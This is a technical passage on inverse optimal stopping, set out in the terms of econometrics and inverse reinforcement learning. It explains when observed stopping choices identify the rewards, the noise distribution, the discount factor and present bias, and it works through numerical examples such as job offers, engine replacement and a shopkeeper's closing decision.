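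These two people do share a comparison that doesn't involve the next step. Norets and Tang (2012), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, point out that choice probabilities identify the difference between the discounted rewards from taking one action forever and taking the other forever. For a stopping problem, this is the difference between never stopping and stopping at once, excluding the shocks. Waiting forever is worth −0.62 to the first person, who gets 0 by stopping, and 9.38 to the second, who gets 10, so each would lose 0.62 by never stopping.

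### How much comes from the assumed noise?

The person with the standing offer has a negative waiting gain and no prospect of a different offer, yet waits four months out of five. Without noise, they would accept at once, so their entire option value, −log 0.2 = 1.61, comes from the noise. In the shock model, they wait for a month in which the shocks make accepting unusually attractive. In the entropy model, they receive a bonus of 0.50 for each month in which they randomize the decision.

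An observer who assumes a different noise distribution will infer a different objective. The stopping probability implies that waiting beats stopping for 80 percent of shock differences, so the average advantage of waiting must equal the 80th percentile of their distribution. Both that percentile and the value of being able to choose again after seeing new shocks depend on the distribution's shape. For distributions with the same standard deviation, h is −0.062 if the difference between the shocks is logistic, −0.030 if it is normal, and +0.075 if it is uniform, in which case the person gains by waiting. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains more generally that in dynamic models the noise distribution also describes the decision maker's uncertainty about future payoffs, so a wrong assumption distorts the value of continuing.

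Even the mean of the shocks matters, because a person who stops gives up all later shocks. Kang shows that a nonzero mean leaves behaviour unchanged in a problem where every action leads to another decision. If both shocks have mean μ, the formula for h needs an extra term, −γμ. The textbook Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.58λ, which lowers the waiting gain for the standing offer from −0.06 to −0.58.

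Norets and Tang measured how much the payoffs inferred from Rust's model of engine replacement depend on the assumed noise distribution. They kept the other standard assumptions, including a known discount factor, but allowed any noise distribution with a positive density that was the same at every mileage. They simulated data from a logit model with parameters near Rust's estimates, then looked for every payoff function that fitted the resulting choice probabilities under some allowed distribution. If payoffs had to be linear in mileage, this identified set included parameters five times the true ones. Without linearity, it included payoffs more than a thousand times too large. Norets and Tang had fixed the overall size of the noise, so a change of units cannot explain these differences.

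Rare choices explain much of this. The lowest replacement probability in the simulation was about one in 10,000 per month. Under the logit rule, this implies that keeping the engine is better by about 9λ. A noise distribution with a long enough tail can put the figure in the thousands, because an occasional enormous shock would produce the same replacement frequency. When Norets and Tang allowed only distributions close to the logistic, the range of payoffs narrowed considerably. They also applied the method to Rust's records for one group of buses and again found that distributional assumptions could have "an enormous effect" on the estimated parameters. But the noise distribution had little effect on their predictions of how replacement would change if buses accumulated mileage more slowly, except at high mileages.

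Their method still requires the shocks to be independent from one month to the next, given the mileage. Norets and Tang call this perhaps the strongest of their assumptions. It is questionable for engines, because if Zurcher could hear that an engine was wearing badly, he could probably still hear it a month later.

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that when the state varies continuously, the data can identify both the payoffs and the noise distribution up to a choice of units. This requires payoffs that are linear in known functions of the state, shocks independent of the state, and several technical conditions, one of which rules out models like Rust's, where every state variable is a function of mileage. They say point identification is impossible with finitely many states and continuous noise of unknown shape.

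Buchholz and colleagues also simulated choices with two-peaked noise and two payoff coefficients of 0.5. An estimator that wrongly assumed logit noise put both at about 0.2, with small standard errors. Part of that drop is only a change of unit, since the simulated noise was wider than the estimator assumed. The ratio of the coefficients does not depend on the unit, and its error was much smaller. The true ratio was 1, and the estimates were 1.1 in one experiment and 1.2 in another.

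Some approaches fall between assuming a fully known noise distribution and leaving it fully unknown. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) models the noise as a mixture of Gumbel-type distributions and lets the number of components vary. It also describes work by Christensen and Connault, who consider only distributions near the standard one and check how much the predictions of Rust's model can change.

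As λ approaches zero, choices become deterministic and the extra information disappears. With λ = 0.5, Ana stops in state 1 on about one visit in 13. With λ = 0.1, she stops there on one visit in 22,000, and with λ = 0.05, on one in about 500 million. Unlimited data would still determine h for any positive λ, but the observer would have to rely on increasingly rare departures from her usual choice. The inferred advantage of waiting then depends on the far tail of the noise distribution, where data are scarcest. An observer who sees Ana stop once in 22,000 visits will conclude that waiting is better by 5.5 standard deviations of the noise if the noise is logistic, but by only 3.9 if it is normal. At λ = 0 she never stops in state 1, and the observer has only the inequalities for an exact rule.

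## What separates the reward for waiting from the payoff for stopping?

Suppose the observer knows the noise distribution and has computed the waiting gain h = g + γPG − G in every state. Each value of h combines two unknowns, the reward for waiting g and the payoff for stopping G, so the observer needs a second number per state to separate them. The observer can get it by learning g or G from another source, or by watching the same person under a different discount factor, a different transition law or a deadline.

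### When one reward is known

If the observer knows G, then g = h + G − γPG. For example, an observer who knows what houses sell for can work out what it costs a homeowner to keep one on the market. If the observer knows g instead, the same equation becomes

(I − γP)G = g − h,

which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The solution is the value of waiting forever minus the discounted total of all the waiting gains along the way. For the standing job offer with h = −0.062 and γ = 0.9, someone who knows that g = 0.938 can calculate that the job is worth (0.938 + 0.062)/0.1 = 10.

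The observer can also mix the two, using a known G in some states and a known g in the rest. Let K be the states where G is known and U the others. Then the missing payoffs solve

(I − γP_UU)G_U = g_U − h_U + γP_UK G_K,

which again has one solution. One known reward in each state is enough, whichever it is.

Mistakes about g lead to larger errors than mistakes about G. If the observer's figure for G is wrong by at most 1 in every state, the inferred g is wrong by at most 1 + γ. If the figure for g is too high by 1 everywhere, the inferred G is too high by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. In the standing-offer example, an observer who assumes that the reward for waiting is zero will value the job at 0.62 instead of 10.

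Sometimes the observer knows only the form of a reward. Suppose that a job seeker's choices are noisy, that each period of search costs c, and that accepting an offer x is worth a + bx, with a, b and c unknown. Offers are still uniform on [0,1], so

h(x) = −c − (1 − γ)a + γb/2 − bx.

The slope gives b, but the level gives only the sum c + (1 − γ)a, so c and a can't be determined separately. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to the value of every job lowers h by 1, because a one-period delay reduces a job's value by a tenth. Raising the search cost by 1 lowers h by the same amount.

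### Two discount factors

Now suppose the observer watches the same person, with the same g, G and P, under two known discount factors. Write h₁ and h₂ for the waiting gains in the two environments. Subtracting one from the other leaves

h₁ − h₂ = (γ₁ − γ₂)PG.

The observer can therefore calculate PG, the expected payoff one step ahead. Since g − G = h₁ − γ₁PG, the observer also learns how much better waiting is than stopping for someone who ignores the future. To recover G from PG, the observer has to invert P, which is possible if and only if φ = 0 is the only solution of Pφ = 0. If a nonzero φ satisfies Pφ = 0, adding it to both g and G changes neither h₁ nor h₂.

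In the standing-offer example, P = 1, because waiting always leads back to the same state. The person with g = 0.938 and G = 10 has a waiting gain of h₁ = −0.062 when γ₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = −4.062 when γ₂ = 0.5. Dividing the difference in waiting gains, 4, by the difference in discount factors, 0.4, gives G = 10. The other person, with g = −0.062 and G = 0, has a waiting gain of −0.062 under both discount factors. Both people accept with probability 0.2 a month when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, the person with the valuable job (G = 10) accepts with probability 0.98 a month and the other with probability 0.40.

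The method fails for the job seeker whose offers are independent, unless the cost of search is the same in every state. The next offer doesn't depend on the present one, so PG is the average payoff whatever the current offer, and the observer learns only that average about G from the comparison. With a constant search cost, the observer can use g − G to find how the payoffs differ, and the average then determines their level. In the three-state chain from the earlier example, P is invertible, so two discount factors determine both rewards without any assumption about their form.

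All of this requires G to be the same number under both discount factors. That is reasonable for a lump sum, such as the price of a house, but a job pays wages over time. If it pays y per period forever, starting at once, then G = y/(1 − γ), which changes with γ. For the standing offer, h is then g − y under every discount factor, and comparing discount factors reveals nothing new. When wages vary between states,

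h = g − y + γ(Py − y)/(1 − γ),

so two discount factors identify Py − y, the expected change in the wage on offer. If every state can be reached from every other, this determines wages up to a common constant. The observer still can't tell whether the person enjoys both unemployment and work or dislikes both.

### Two transition laws

If the discount factor stays the same and the transition law changes from P₁ to P₂, the difference is

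h₁ − h₂ = γ(P₁ − P₂)G.

Adding a constant k to G does not change the right-hand side, because each row of P₁ and P₂ sums to one. The observer can recover G up to such a constant if and only if every solution φ of (P₁ − P₂)φ = 0 is constant. The waiting reward is then known up to the constant (1 − γ)k.

The two people with standing offers differ by such a constant. One person's G is higher by 10 and g is higher by (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1, so changing the transition law will never tell them apart. The observer would need to see their decisions under a second discount factor, or know the payoff in a single state.

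A small change in the transition law also gives little information. In the altered three-state chain, waiting in state 2 always leads to state 3, whereas before it led to state 1 half the time. The waiting gain in state 2 falls by 0.45 times the difference between the payoffs in states 1 and 3, and the other waiting gains stay the same. The observer learns that difference but nothing about the payoff in state 2. If the law also changed in state 1, so that waiting there always led back to state 1, the observer would learn the other difference. To learn all the payoff differences among n states, the observer needs the transition law to change in at least n − 1 of them.

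### The general condition

Cao and colleagues give a condition that covers both cases and any number of actions. They call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁ − γ₁P₁ₐw₁ = w₂ − γ₂P₂ₐw₂ for every action a

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition laws under action a. Their Theorem 2 states that if two people share a reward function and their environments are value-distinguishing, the observer can recover that function up to a constant. The two sides of the equation are potential shaping in the two environments, and only a change in the rewards that counts as shaping in both fits all the behaviour.

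To apply this to stopping, add an end state in which nothing is received. The equation for the action of stopping then makes w₁ and w₂ equal to the same function φ, apart from a constant that the zero reward in the end state rules out. The equation for waiting becomes γ₁P₁φ = γ₂P₂φ. So two stopping problems are value-distinguishing if and only if

(γ₁P₁ − γ₂P₂)φ = 0 forces φ = 0.

When only the discount factor differs, the condition requires P to be invertible. When only the transition law differs, the condition always fails, because every constant φ satisfies the equation. Under Theorem 2, rewards can be recovered up to one constant added to every reward, including the reward after stopping. Raising G by k and g by (1 − γ)k is a different change, and a different transition law does not rule it out. Cao and colleagues show that two discount rates are always enough in problems with linear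 dynamics and quadratic rewards, but the job seeker with independent offers faces a stopping problem where they are not.

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a rank calculation. Place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action, then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For three people in three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1. Using more environments matters for stopping because two environments may each change the transition law in only a few states, while several together cover enough states to identify the reward.

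Rolland and colleagues also consider rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. The matrix in the rank condition then has d more columns, and the condition is easier to satisfy with fewer features. If no combination of the features gives the same reward everywhere, the weights can be recovered exactly, not just up to a constant. The job seeker's rewards have this form, with the search cost, the fixed value of having a job and the offer as features.

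Another of their results is that if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves on its own whatever anyone does, no number of environments identifies the reward, even up to a constant. A person who likes sunshine gets the same pleasure from it under every action, so that pleasure never affects a choice. In stopping problems, too, the decision maker usually has no influence on the process. A shareholder deciding when to sell cannot move the share price, for example. But the difficulty arises only if the person still cares about the process after stopping. If the person receives nothing after stopping, a reward that depends on the share price comes only while waiting, so it does affect the choice of when to sell.

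### When the equations are nearly singular

Even when a system of equations determines the reward up to a constant, the solution can be too sensitive to error to be useful. Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of the recovered reward depends on the ratio between the system's largest and second-smallest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest singular value is zero here because the constant is never identified. If the second smallest is close to zero, some large changes in the reward barely affect behaviour, so a small error in the estimated behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

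For the standing offer, an error of 0.01 in h₁ − h₂ causes an error of 0.025 in G if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and an error of 1 if they are 0.9 and 0.89.

The transition law also matters. Suppose there are two states, and waiting leads back to the same state with probability 0.51 and to the other with probability 0.49. The current state barely predicts the next one, so the expected payoffs one step ahead differ by only 0.02 times as much as the payoffs themselves. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, errors in the measured difference are multiplied by 1/(0.4 × 0.02) = 125.

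An observer can also easily overlook a failure of the condition. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so checking it on estimated transition laws can mislead. If job offers are independent, every row of P is the same and P cannot be inverted. But rows estimated from a finite sample will differ slightly, so the estimated matrix will usually be invertible. An observer who inverts it will get an answer for every payoff, but those answers will be mostly sampling error.

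### Deadlines

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. Suppose that g and G don't change over time and that anyone who has not stopped by the deadline receives nothing afterwards. On the last date, waiting gives g and stopping gives G, so the stopping probabilities reveal g − G, which is h for a discount factor of zero. On the date before, waiting leads to one more choice, and the formula for h applies as usual. Together, the two dates give g − G and PG. If people are still waiting in every state on both dates, the observer can recover both rewards under the same condition as before, that Pφ = 0 only if φ = 0.

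In the standing-offer example, suppose now that the offer is about to expire. The person for whom the job is worth 10 lets it lapse with probability of about one in 8,600, while the person for whom it is worth nothing does so with probability 48 percent. Earlier dates add no further information about g and G, but they provide a test, because h should come out the same on all of them.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that stay constant over time in finite-horizon problems where each action's outcome is certain. They distinguish two levels of success: identifying the total reward of each complete path, relative to other paths from the same start, and identifying the reward for each action in each state, up to a constant. In their model, an observer can always identify the path totals when there is a single starting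 state.

To recover the individual rewards, the observer needs paths that combine them in enough different ways. Kim and colleagues represent the problem as a network of state-action pairs. When every pair can be reached from every other and the horizon is long enough, the individual rewards are identified if and only if the lengths of the network's loops have no common factor greater than one. A single place where the decision maker can stay put meets this condition, because it creates a loop of length one. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that neuroscientists inferring what mice value from how they move through a maze should give the mice somewhere to remain still.

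Stopping can't be undone, so this equivalence does not apply to it directly, but the distinction between the two levels is still useful. Consider a collector with one case of wine that ages predictably. Each path means keeping the wine to some age and then selling it. The totals show how much better it is to sell at one age than another, which is the same information as h, but not how much of the benefit of keeping the wine comes from the pleasure of owning it and how much from the higher price later. The wine never returns to an earlier age, so no other path combines the same rewards differently.

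Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions, which Kim and colleagues had left as an open problem, and allowed any known reward at the deadline. The rewards are identified up to a constant if every state can be reached by the end and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of discounted time in each state. In a stopping problem, the decision maker has only one way to continue, so much of this variation has to come from the process.

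If rewards can change over time without restriction, each date again has one free number per state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers two restrictions. One is that rewards change rarely, so the method looks for an explanation with the fewest changes. It starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each period of constant rewards for as long as one reward function can explain the behaviour. The paper proves that this finds the smallest number of changes in reasonable computing time. For a job seeker, it might identify the month in which unemployment benefit ran out. But if several constant rewards fit a period, the algorithm picks one of them, so separating g from G within that period still depends on P.

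The other restriction is that the rewards at all dates are combinations of a few features, which the observer does not know in advance. A matrix of the rewards with one column per date then has low rank. Finding the lowest-rank matrix is hard, so the method minimizes the sum of the singular values instead. In a stopping problem, such a matrix might describe someone whose reward for waiting and payoff for stopping each follow a fixed pattern across states, with only the size of each pattern changing over time.

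Both methods replace missing data with an assumption about simplicity, and the first needs a lot of data even when the assumption is true. The paper tested it on simulated movements around a grid of 25 cells over 50 steps, with five changes in the reward. The method found all five changes when given the exact choice probabilities or 8 million recorded paths, but an average of only 3.5 with 1 million paths and 1.1 with 200,000. Stopping data would be even sparser, because people leave the sample when they stop. If 20 percent stop each month, only about 14 in a million are still waiting after 50 months, yet separating g from G depends on the dates just before the deadline.

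### A hidden payment in continuous time

The observer may know most of the payoff but suspect that a part is missing, such as a private benefit that depends on the date. Kruse and Strack show when an observer can recover the missing part from an exact stopping rule, with no noise in the choices.

In their model, a state X moves continuously and randomly along a line until a deadline T. While waiting, the decision maker receives g(t,x) per unit of time, and on stopping receives G(t,x) plus an unknown payment q(t). Any discounting is already included in these functions. The waiting gain per unit of time, leaving out q, is

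h(t,x) = g(t,x) + the expected rate of change of G.

The main assumption is that h never rises as x rises, so waiting becomes less attractive at higher states. The regularity conditions require that G be smooth and that the drift and volatility of X, and the functions g, G and h, change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in x. The stopping barrier b(t) may jump, but its downward jumps must add up to a finite amount, and it must take its new value at the moment of each jump.

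Under these conditions, for any payment q, the decision maker stops in all states above some barrier. If the process starts at two different levels and both paths receive the same random shocks, the lower path never overtakes the higher one, so its waiting gain is always at least as large. Therefore, if stopping is best at the lower level, it is also best at the higher one. Conversely, every barrier that meets the regularity conditions is optimal for some payment. If h strictly falls as x rises, the decision maker also strictly prefers to wait everywhere below the barrier. Otherwise, the decision maker may be indifferent between waiting and stopping, like the gambler in a free fair game.

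The payment is unique once its value at the deadline is fixed. Setting that value to zero gives

q(t) = E[ ∫ h(s, X̃ₛ) ds ], with s running from t to T.

X̃ is a reflected version of the process X. It starts on the barrier at time t and moves like X, except that it is pushed down just enough to stay at or below the barrier.

Let A be the total value minus G, so that A equals q on the barrier. Where the barrier is well behaved, the value and the payoff meet smoothly, so A has zero slope in x there. Pushing the process slightly down from the barrier then leaves A unchanged, which is why the reflected process is used. Between pushes, A is expected to fall at the rate h, the rate at which the decision maker gains by waiting. A is zero at the deadline, so its starting value, q(t), must equal the total gain from waiting expected along the reflected path.

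For example, suppose a firm loses x per year, where a negative x is a profit, so h = −x. The loss follows a Brownian motion with a standard deviation of 1 after one year. The owner doesn't discount, can close the firm at no cost and must close it by year T. The observer sees that the owner closes the firm as soon as it stops making a profit, so the barrier is b = 0. Without a hidden payment, this would be too early, because a firm that is just breaking even may become profitable again, and the owner can still close it if it doesn't.

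After u years, the reflected process lies on average 0.80√u below the barrier, so the firm's expected profit is 0.80√u. Adding this up until the deadline gives

q(t) = 0.53(T − t)^(3/2).

The owner behaves as if closing the firm brought a bonus of 0.53 with one year left and 1.50 with two years left. The observer found a unique answer only by assuming that the missing reward is paid on stopping. A bonus that shrinks with time has the same effect as a running cost, in this case 0.80√(T − t) per year, so the owner may benefit from closing the firm or may dislike running it.

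Kruse and Strack mainly treat the problem as one of design. A government might pay a drug company to launch a treatment earlier, or an investor might want an entrepreneur to close a firm once there is a 60 percent chance that it has become unprofitable. But they also mention inferring the cost of deliberation from how long people take to decide, which is the observer's problem. An observer who believes that nothing is missing can use the same formula as a test, because a barrier is optimal for the known payoffs if and only if the integral is zero at every date.

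The restrictions on the payment and on the payoffs both matter. If the hidden payment could depend on x as well as on the date, it could make any stopping region optimal. If h is not monotone, some barriers have no payment that supports them. For example, suppose the payoffs and the process are the same for x and −x. Then anyone who stops at a high positive x must also be willing to stop at −x, and no payment that depends only on the date can change that.

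### Recovering the process instead

Klimmek (2013), in *Parameter dependent optimal thresholds, indifference levels and inverse optimal stopping problems*, reverses what is known and unknown. The observer knows the rewards and the discount rate, and wants to recover the random process that the decision maker has in mind. The data are valuations rather than stopping decisions. For example, an investor might state what a share is worth to them at each possible rate of tax on its sale.

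These valuations contain information about timing. Suppose a slightly better tax rate would raise the payoff on sale by 1 and the value of the investment today by 0.7. The selling date was already optimal, so adjusting it in response to a small tax change has no first-order effect on today's value. The investor must therefore expect the discount factor at the time of sale to average 0.7. Repeating this calculation for every tax rate shows how long the investor expects to wait, but not which share price they are waiting for.

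Klimmek shows that many processes are therefore consistent with the same valuations. To choose between them, the observer also needs the investor's indifference levels, meaning, for each share price, the tax rate at which the investor would be willing to sell at once. Together, the valuations and indifference levels determine the process over the range of prices that the levels cover, but not fully outside it. In one of Klimmek's examples, the process starts at 0 and the investor's selling thresholds are all at 1 or above. Two processes that behave identically above 1 but have different volatility below it give the same valuations, even though the process has to pass through the lower range before the investor sells.

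## Can patience be told apart from payoffs?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the discount factor is known. Having to infer it as well adds another ambiguity, because a person who keeps waiting may care a great deal about the future or may like waiting.

### Every discount factor fits

John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices alone cannot settle this, even if the observer knows the noise distribution and the payoff from one of the actions. For stopping problems the proof is short. Suppose choices follow the logit rule with λ = 1, and the observer knows G, the transition law P and the stopping probability p in every state. Pick any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Since V = G − log p, the waiting reward

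g = V − γPV + log(1 − p)

reproduces every stopping probability exactly. Each discount factor has one such g, and more data will never favour one pair over another.

The person with the standing job offer accepts with probability 0.2 each month. If the job is worth 0, the formula gives g = 1.386 − 1.609γ. With γ = 0.9, the person slightly dislikes each month of waiting (g = −0.06). With γ = 0.5, they enjoy it (+0.58), and with γ = 0, they enjoy it a lot (+1.39).

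Researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95 (Abbring and Daljord, 2019, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). Most applied studies choose a value between 0.9 and 0.99, but estimates are often lower (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026, *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*).

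### Two states that differ only in their future

The observer needs an exclusion restriction to infer the discount factor γ. Abbring and Daljord consider two states with the same present reward but different futures. If a person waits more readily in one state, the difference must be due to the future, and its size shows how much the person cares about the future.

Suppose a shopkeeper can close for good at any time and gets nothing for closing, so G = 0. We observe two situations with the same profit this month. In the first, a competitor will open next month, and the shopkeeper will then close with probability 0.5. In the second there is no competitor, and next month's closing probability is 0.1. With G = 0, the logit rule becomes

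log((1 − p)/p) = g − γP log p.

The left side is the log-odds of waiting. Subtracting the equation for the second state from the equation for the first removes g:

log-odds(s₁) − log-odds(s₂) = γ[(P log p)(s₂) − (P log p)(s₁)].

The bracket is log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.609. If the log-odds of staying open this month differ by −1.448, then γ = 1.448/1.609 = 0.9. This would happen if, for example, the shopkeeper closes this month with probability 18 percent when expecting a competitor and 5 percent otherwise. If the probability when expecting a competitor were 10.5 percent, γ would be 0.5. If both probabilities were 5 percent, γ would be 0, because the shopkeeper would be ignoring the competitor until it arrived.

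The equation has a unique solution whenever the bracket is not zero. The observer can check this rank condition from the data. If the job seeker's offers are independent, the condition fails for every pair of offers.

An exclusion restriction is less powerful when no action ends the decision process, because both actions then lead to futures whose values depend on γ, and γ enters the equation many times. Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a similar rank condition, the solutions for γ are isolated points, with only finitely many below any cut-off less than 1. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. A person may respond to a change in the future because they care a little about a large difference in future values or a lot about a small one, and the size of that difference depends on γ. In a stopping problem, the observer can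 calculate next period's option value directly from the stopping probability, so γ appears only once.

Engine replacement also gives an equation with one solution, because a new engine's future does not depend on the old one's mileage. But the observer would need two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run but has different prospects, which Abbring and Daljord concede may be questionable. They find the restriction more natural in a study of games consoles, where better games expected in future make a console more valuable later but not today. Another study they cite uses solar panel subsidies that change a household's later energy costs but not the price of installation.

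The rank condition for identifying the discount factor can also fail for an economic reason. A firm that can leave a market and return at no cost will consider only the current period's profit, so its entries and exits carry no information about its discount factor. Stopping decisions are informative about patience partly because they are hard to reverse.

### What the shopkeeper's discount factor rests on

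The result in the shop example depends on the assumption that G = 0. When G is not zero, the equation for the log-odds has the waiting gain h in place of g, so the method needs two states with the same h. States with equal profits may have different waiting gains if the payoff for closing is expected to change. Suppose the shopkeeper owns the premises, and the competitor's arrival will raise their price by 0.5. If γ is 0.9 and next month's closing probabilities are still 0.5 and 0.1, this month's log-odds will differ by only −0.998. An observer who assumes G = 0 will then conclude that γ = 0.62.

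Magnac and Thesmar's own exclusion restriction avoids this problem. It requires two states to have the same "current value", which compares taking one action now and a reference action next period with taking the reference action in both periods. Abbring and Daljord object that the restriction is hard to justify because people rarely follow such plans. In a stopping problem, though, the current value is the waiting gain h.

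The inferred discount factor γ also depends on the assumed noise distribution. With logistic noise, closing probabilities of 18.3 and 5 percent this month and 50 and 10 percent next month give γ = 0.90. If the difference between the shocks is normal, the same four numbers give 0.80, and if it is uniform, they give 0.48. The scale of the noise cancels out in this example, so these differences come only from its shape. Abbring and Daljord report that, in Norets and Tang's analysis, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits if the noise can have any continuous distribution that does not depend on the state.

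The data can contradict an exclusion restriction, which is an advantage over assuming that γ is 0.95. The inferred γ might be negative or greater than 1, or two pairs of states might give different values. But a false restriction can still produce a believable value of γ, as it did for the shopkeeper who owned the premises.

### The same state on two dates

When there is a deadline, the observer can compare the same state on two dates. The state and its rewards stay the same while the number of remaining chances falls. Bajari, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Identification and semiparametric estimation of a finite horizon dynamic discrete choice model*, used this idea to establish when the observer can infer the discount factor. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019), in *Comments on “Identification and Semiparametric Estimation…”*, restate the result as an exclusion restriction on time and give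 an explicit formula. For dates t and u it is

γ = [log-odds_t(s) − log-odds_u(s)] / [(P log p_(u+1))(s) − (P log p_(t+1))(s)].

The derivation assumes G = 0, but the result holds for any G that does not change over time, provided that neither t nor u is the last date. On every date before the last, the log-odds equal h(s) − γ(P log p)(s), where p is taken from the following date and h(s) does not depend on the date.

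For example, suppose the standing offer will expire, the job is worth 0 and γ is 0.9. The person accepts with probability 0.30, 0.37 and 0.52 on the last three dates. Between the first two of these dates, the log-odds of waiting fall by 0.300, and the value of having another chance next month falls by 0.333, from 0.996 to 0.663. The ratio of the two drops is 0.9, which is γ. The person whose job is worth 10 accepts with different probabilities, but the formula still gives 0.9.

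Three consecutive dates are enough. They need not include the deadline, but they shouldn't be too far from it. Many months before the offer expires, the acceptance probability is close to 0.2 on every date, so the formula's numerator and denominator are both nearly zero. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019), in *A Simple and Robust Estimator for Discount Factors in Optimal Stopping*, turn the formula into a linear regression and warn that the estimates become unstable in this situation.

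Bajari and colleagues also give conditions under which the observer can recover the rewards for all actions without fixing any of them in advance. They applied their method to subprime mortgage borrowers, whose decision problem ends when they default. They found that estimating the discount factor, instead of assuming one, was crucial for correctly predicting how borrowers would behave in other circumstances.

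The formula relies on the assumption that rewards stay constant. If the reward for waiting falls as the deadline approaches, perhaps because the person becomes anxious, the estimated discount factor will include the effect of that anxiety.

### Knowing only which reward is larger

Sometimes we can't find two states with equal rewards but do know which reward is larger. Hao and colleagues show that such shape restrictions can still bound the discount factor. In the shop example with G = 0, the difference in this month's profits is

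g(s₁) − g(s₂) = −1.448 + 1.609γ.

γ must be at least 0.9 if the shopkeeper earns at least as much this month in the first situation as in the second, and at most 0.9 if the shopkeeper earns no more in the first. Comparing other pairs of states gives further bounds. Economic theory often implies restrictions of this kind on payoffs, for example that profits rise with prices or that each additional unit of capital adds less than the one before.

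Their method covers decision problems in general and does not require the observer to fix the payoff for one action. They applied it to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, farmers planted corn after corn about 40 percent of the time. For this group, they bounded the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 by assuming only that payoffs rise with market profitability. The whole interval is below the range most studies assume.

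### Present bias

A single discount factor implies that people are consistent over time. If you would rather wait a day for a larger reward when both rewards are a month away, you will still want to wait when the month has passed. Many people don't behave like this. A common model of their preferences gives a stream of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂, … the value

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, called γ until now, and β is an extra discount on all delayed payoffs. A person with β below 1 is present-biased. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, for example, they prefer 100 today to 140 tomorrow, but prefer 140 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days.

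A present-biased person's current preferences conflict with their future ones, so their behaviour depends partly on how they expect to act later. Sophisticated people know they will be just as biased tomorrow, naive people believe they will be consistent from tomorrow on, and partially naive people recognize only part of their future bias.

Present bias changes which objectives are equivalent, so potential shaping can change a present-biased person's decisions. In the standing-offer example with γ = 0.9, adding 10 to the stopping payoff and 1 to the waiting reward changed no decision. If δ = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the same additions raise the value of stopping now by 10 but raise the value of waiting a month and then stopping by only 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.2. They no longer cancel, so the person with the valuable offer is quicker to accept.

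Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study this question for decision problems in general. They prove that the behaviour of someone who discounts non-exponentially generally does not reveal enough about the reward to determine the best policy.

With a deadline and a known noise distribution, however, an observer can hope to detect present bias in the stopping probabilities. Daljord and colleagues show this for sophisticated people whose rewards stay constant over time. For someone with a single discount factor, next period's option value sums up everything that matters about the future, so today's log-odds respond only to next period's stopping probabilities. A present-biased person disagrees with tomorrow's self about the trade-offs that follow, so today's log-odds also respond to stopping probabilities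 on later dates. With G = 0, the response to the option value k dates ahead has weight

βδ[δ(1 − β)]^(k−1).

If β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the weights for the next three dates are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.06. If β = 1, every weight after the first is zero. If future option values do not all move together, the observer can estimate the weights and use them to work out β and δ. Daljord and colleagues restrict the result to sophisticated people because measuring naivety would require other data, such as whether people use commitment devices.

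Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed in a 2015 paper that exclusion restrictions generically identify a model of present bias with hyperbolic discounting. Abbring and Daljord, in *A comment on "Estimating dynamic discrete choice models with hyperbolic discounting"*, find the proof incorrect and incomplete. They also point out that, under Fang and Wang's definition of "generic", a generically identified model might not be identified anywhere. Wang (2021), in *Identification of hyperbolic discount factor in dynamic discrete choice model with multiple terminating actions*, finds that identification is much simpler when the person has several ways to stop.

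### When only the completion date is visible

People who file their taxes or pay a fine at the last minute seem to be procrastinating. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) examines whether the timing of such tasks can show that they are.

In their model, a person can complete a task once, on any date up to a deadline T, and may face a penalty for missing it. Each day's payoff y for completing the task is an independent draw from the same distribution F, and is negative if the task is unpleasant. The person knows F and sees the day's payoff before deciding. The observer sees neither F nor the payoffs, but knows the exact probability p_t that a person who has not yet completed the task does so on date t.

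The person completes the task if y is greater than the value of waiting, v_t. For a sophisticated person,

v_t = βδE[y; y > v_(t+1)] + δ(1 − p_(t+1))v_(t+1),

where E[y; y > v] averages the payoffs above v and counts all others as zero. The first term covers the case in which the person completes the task tomorrow. The second covers the case in which they wait again, and its factor is δ rather than βδ because v_(t+1) already includes the discount β on everything later.

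Heidhues and Strack prove that v_t never rises as the deadline approaches, so the completion probability p_t never falls. This holds for any β and δ, whether the person is sophisticated, naive or in between. The observer could reject the model if one person's completion probability fell from one date to the next, but a falling probability in a mixed population would not be enough to reject it.

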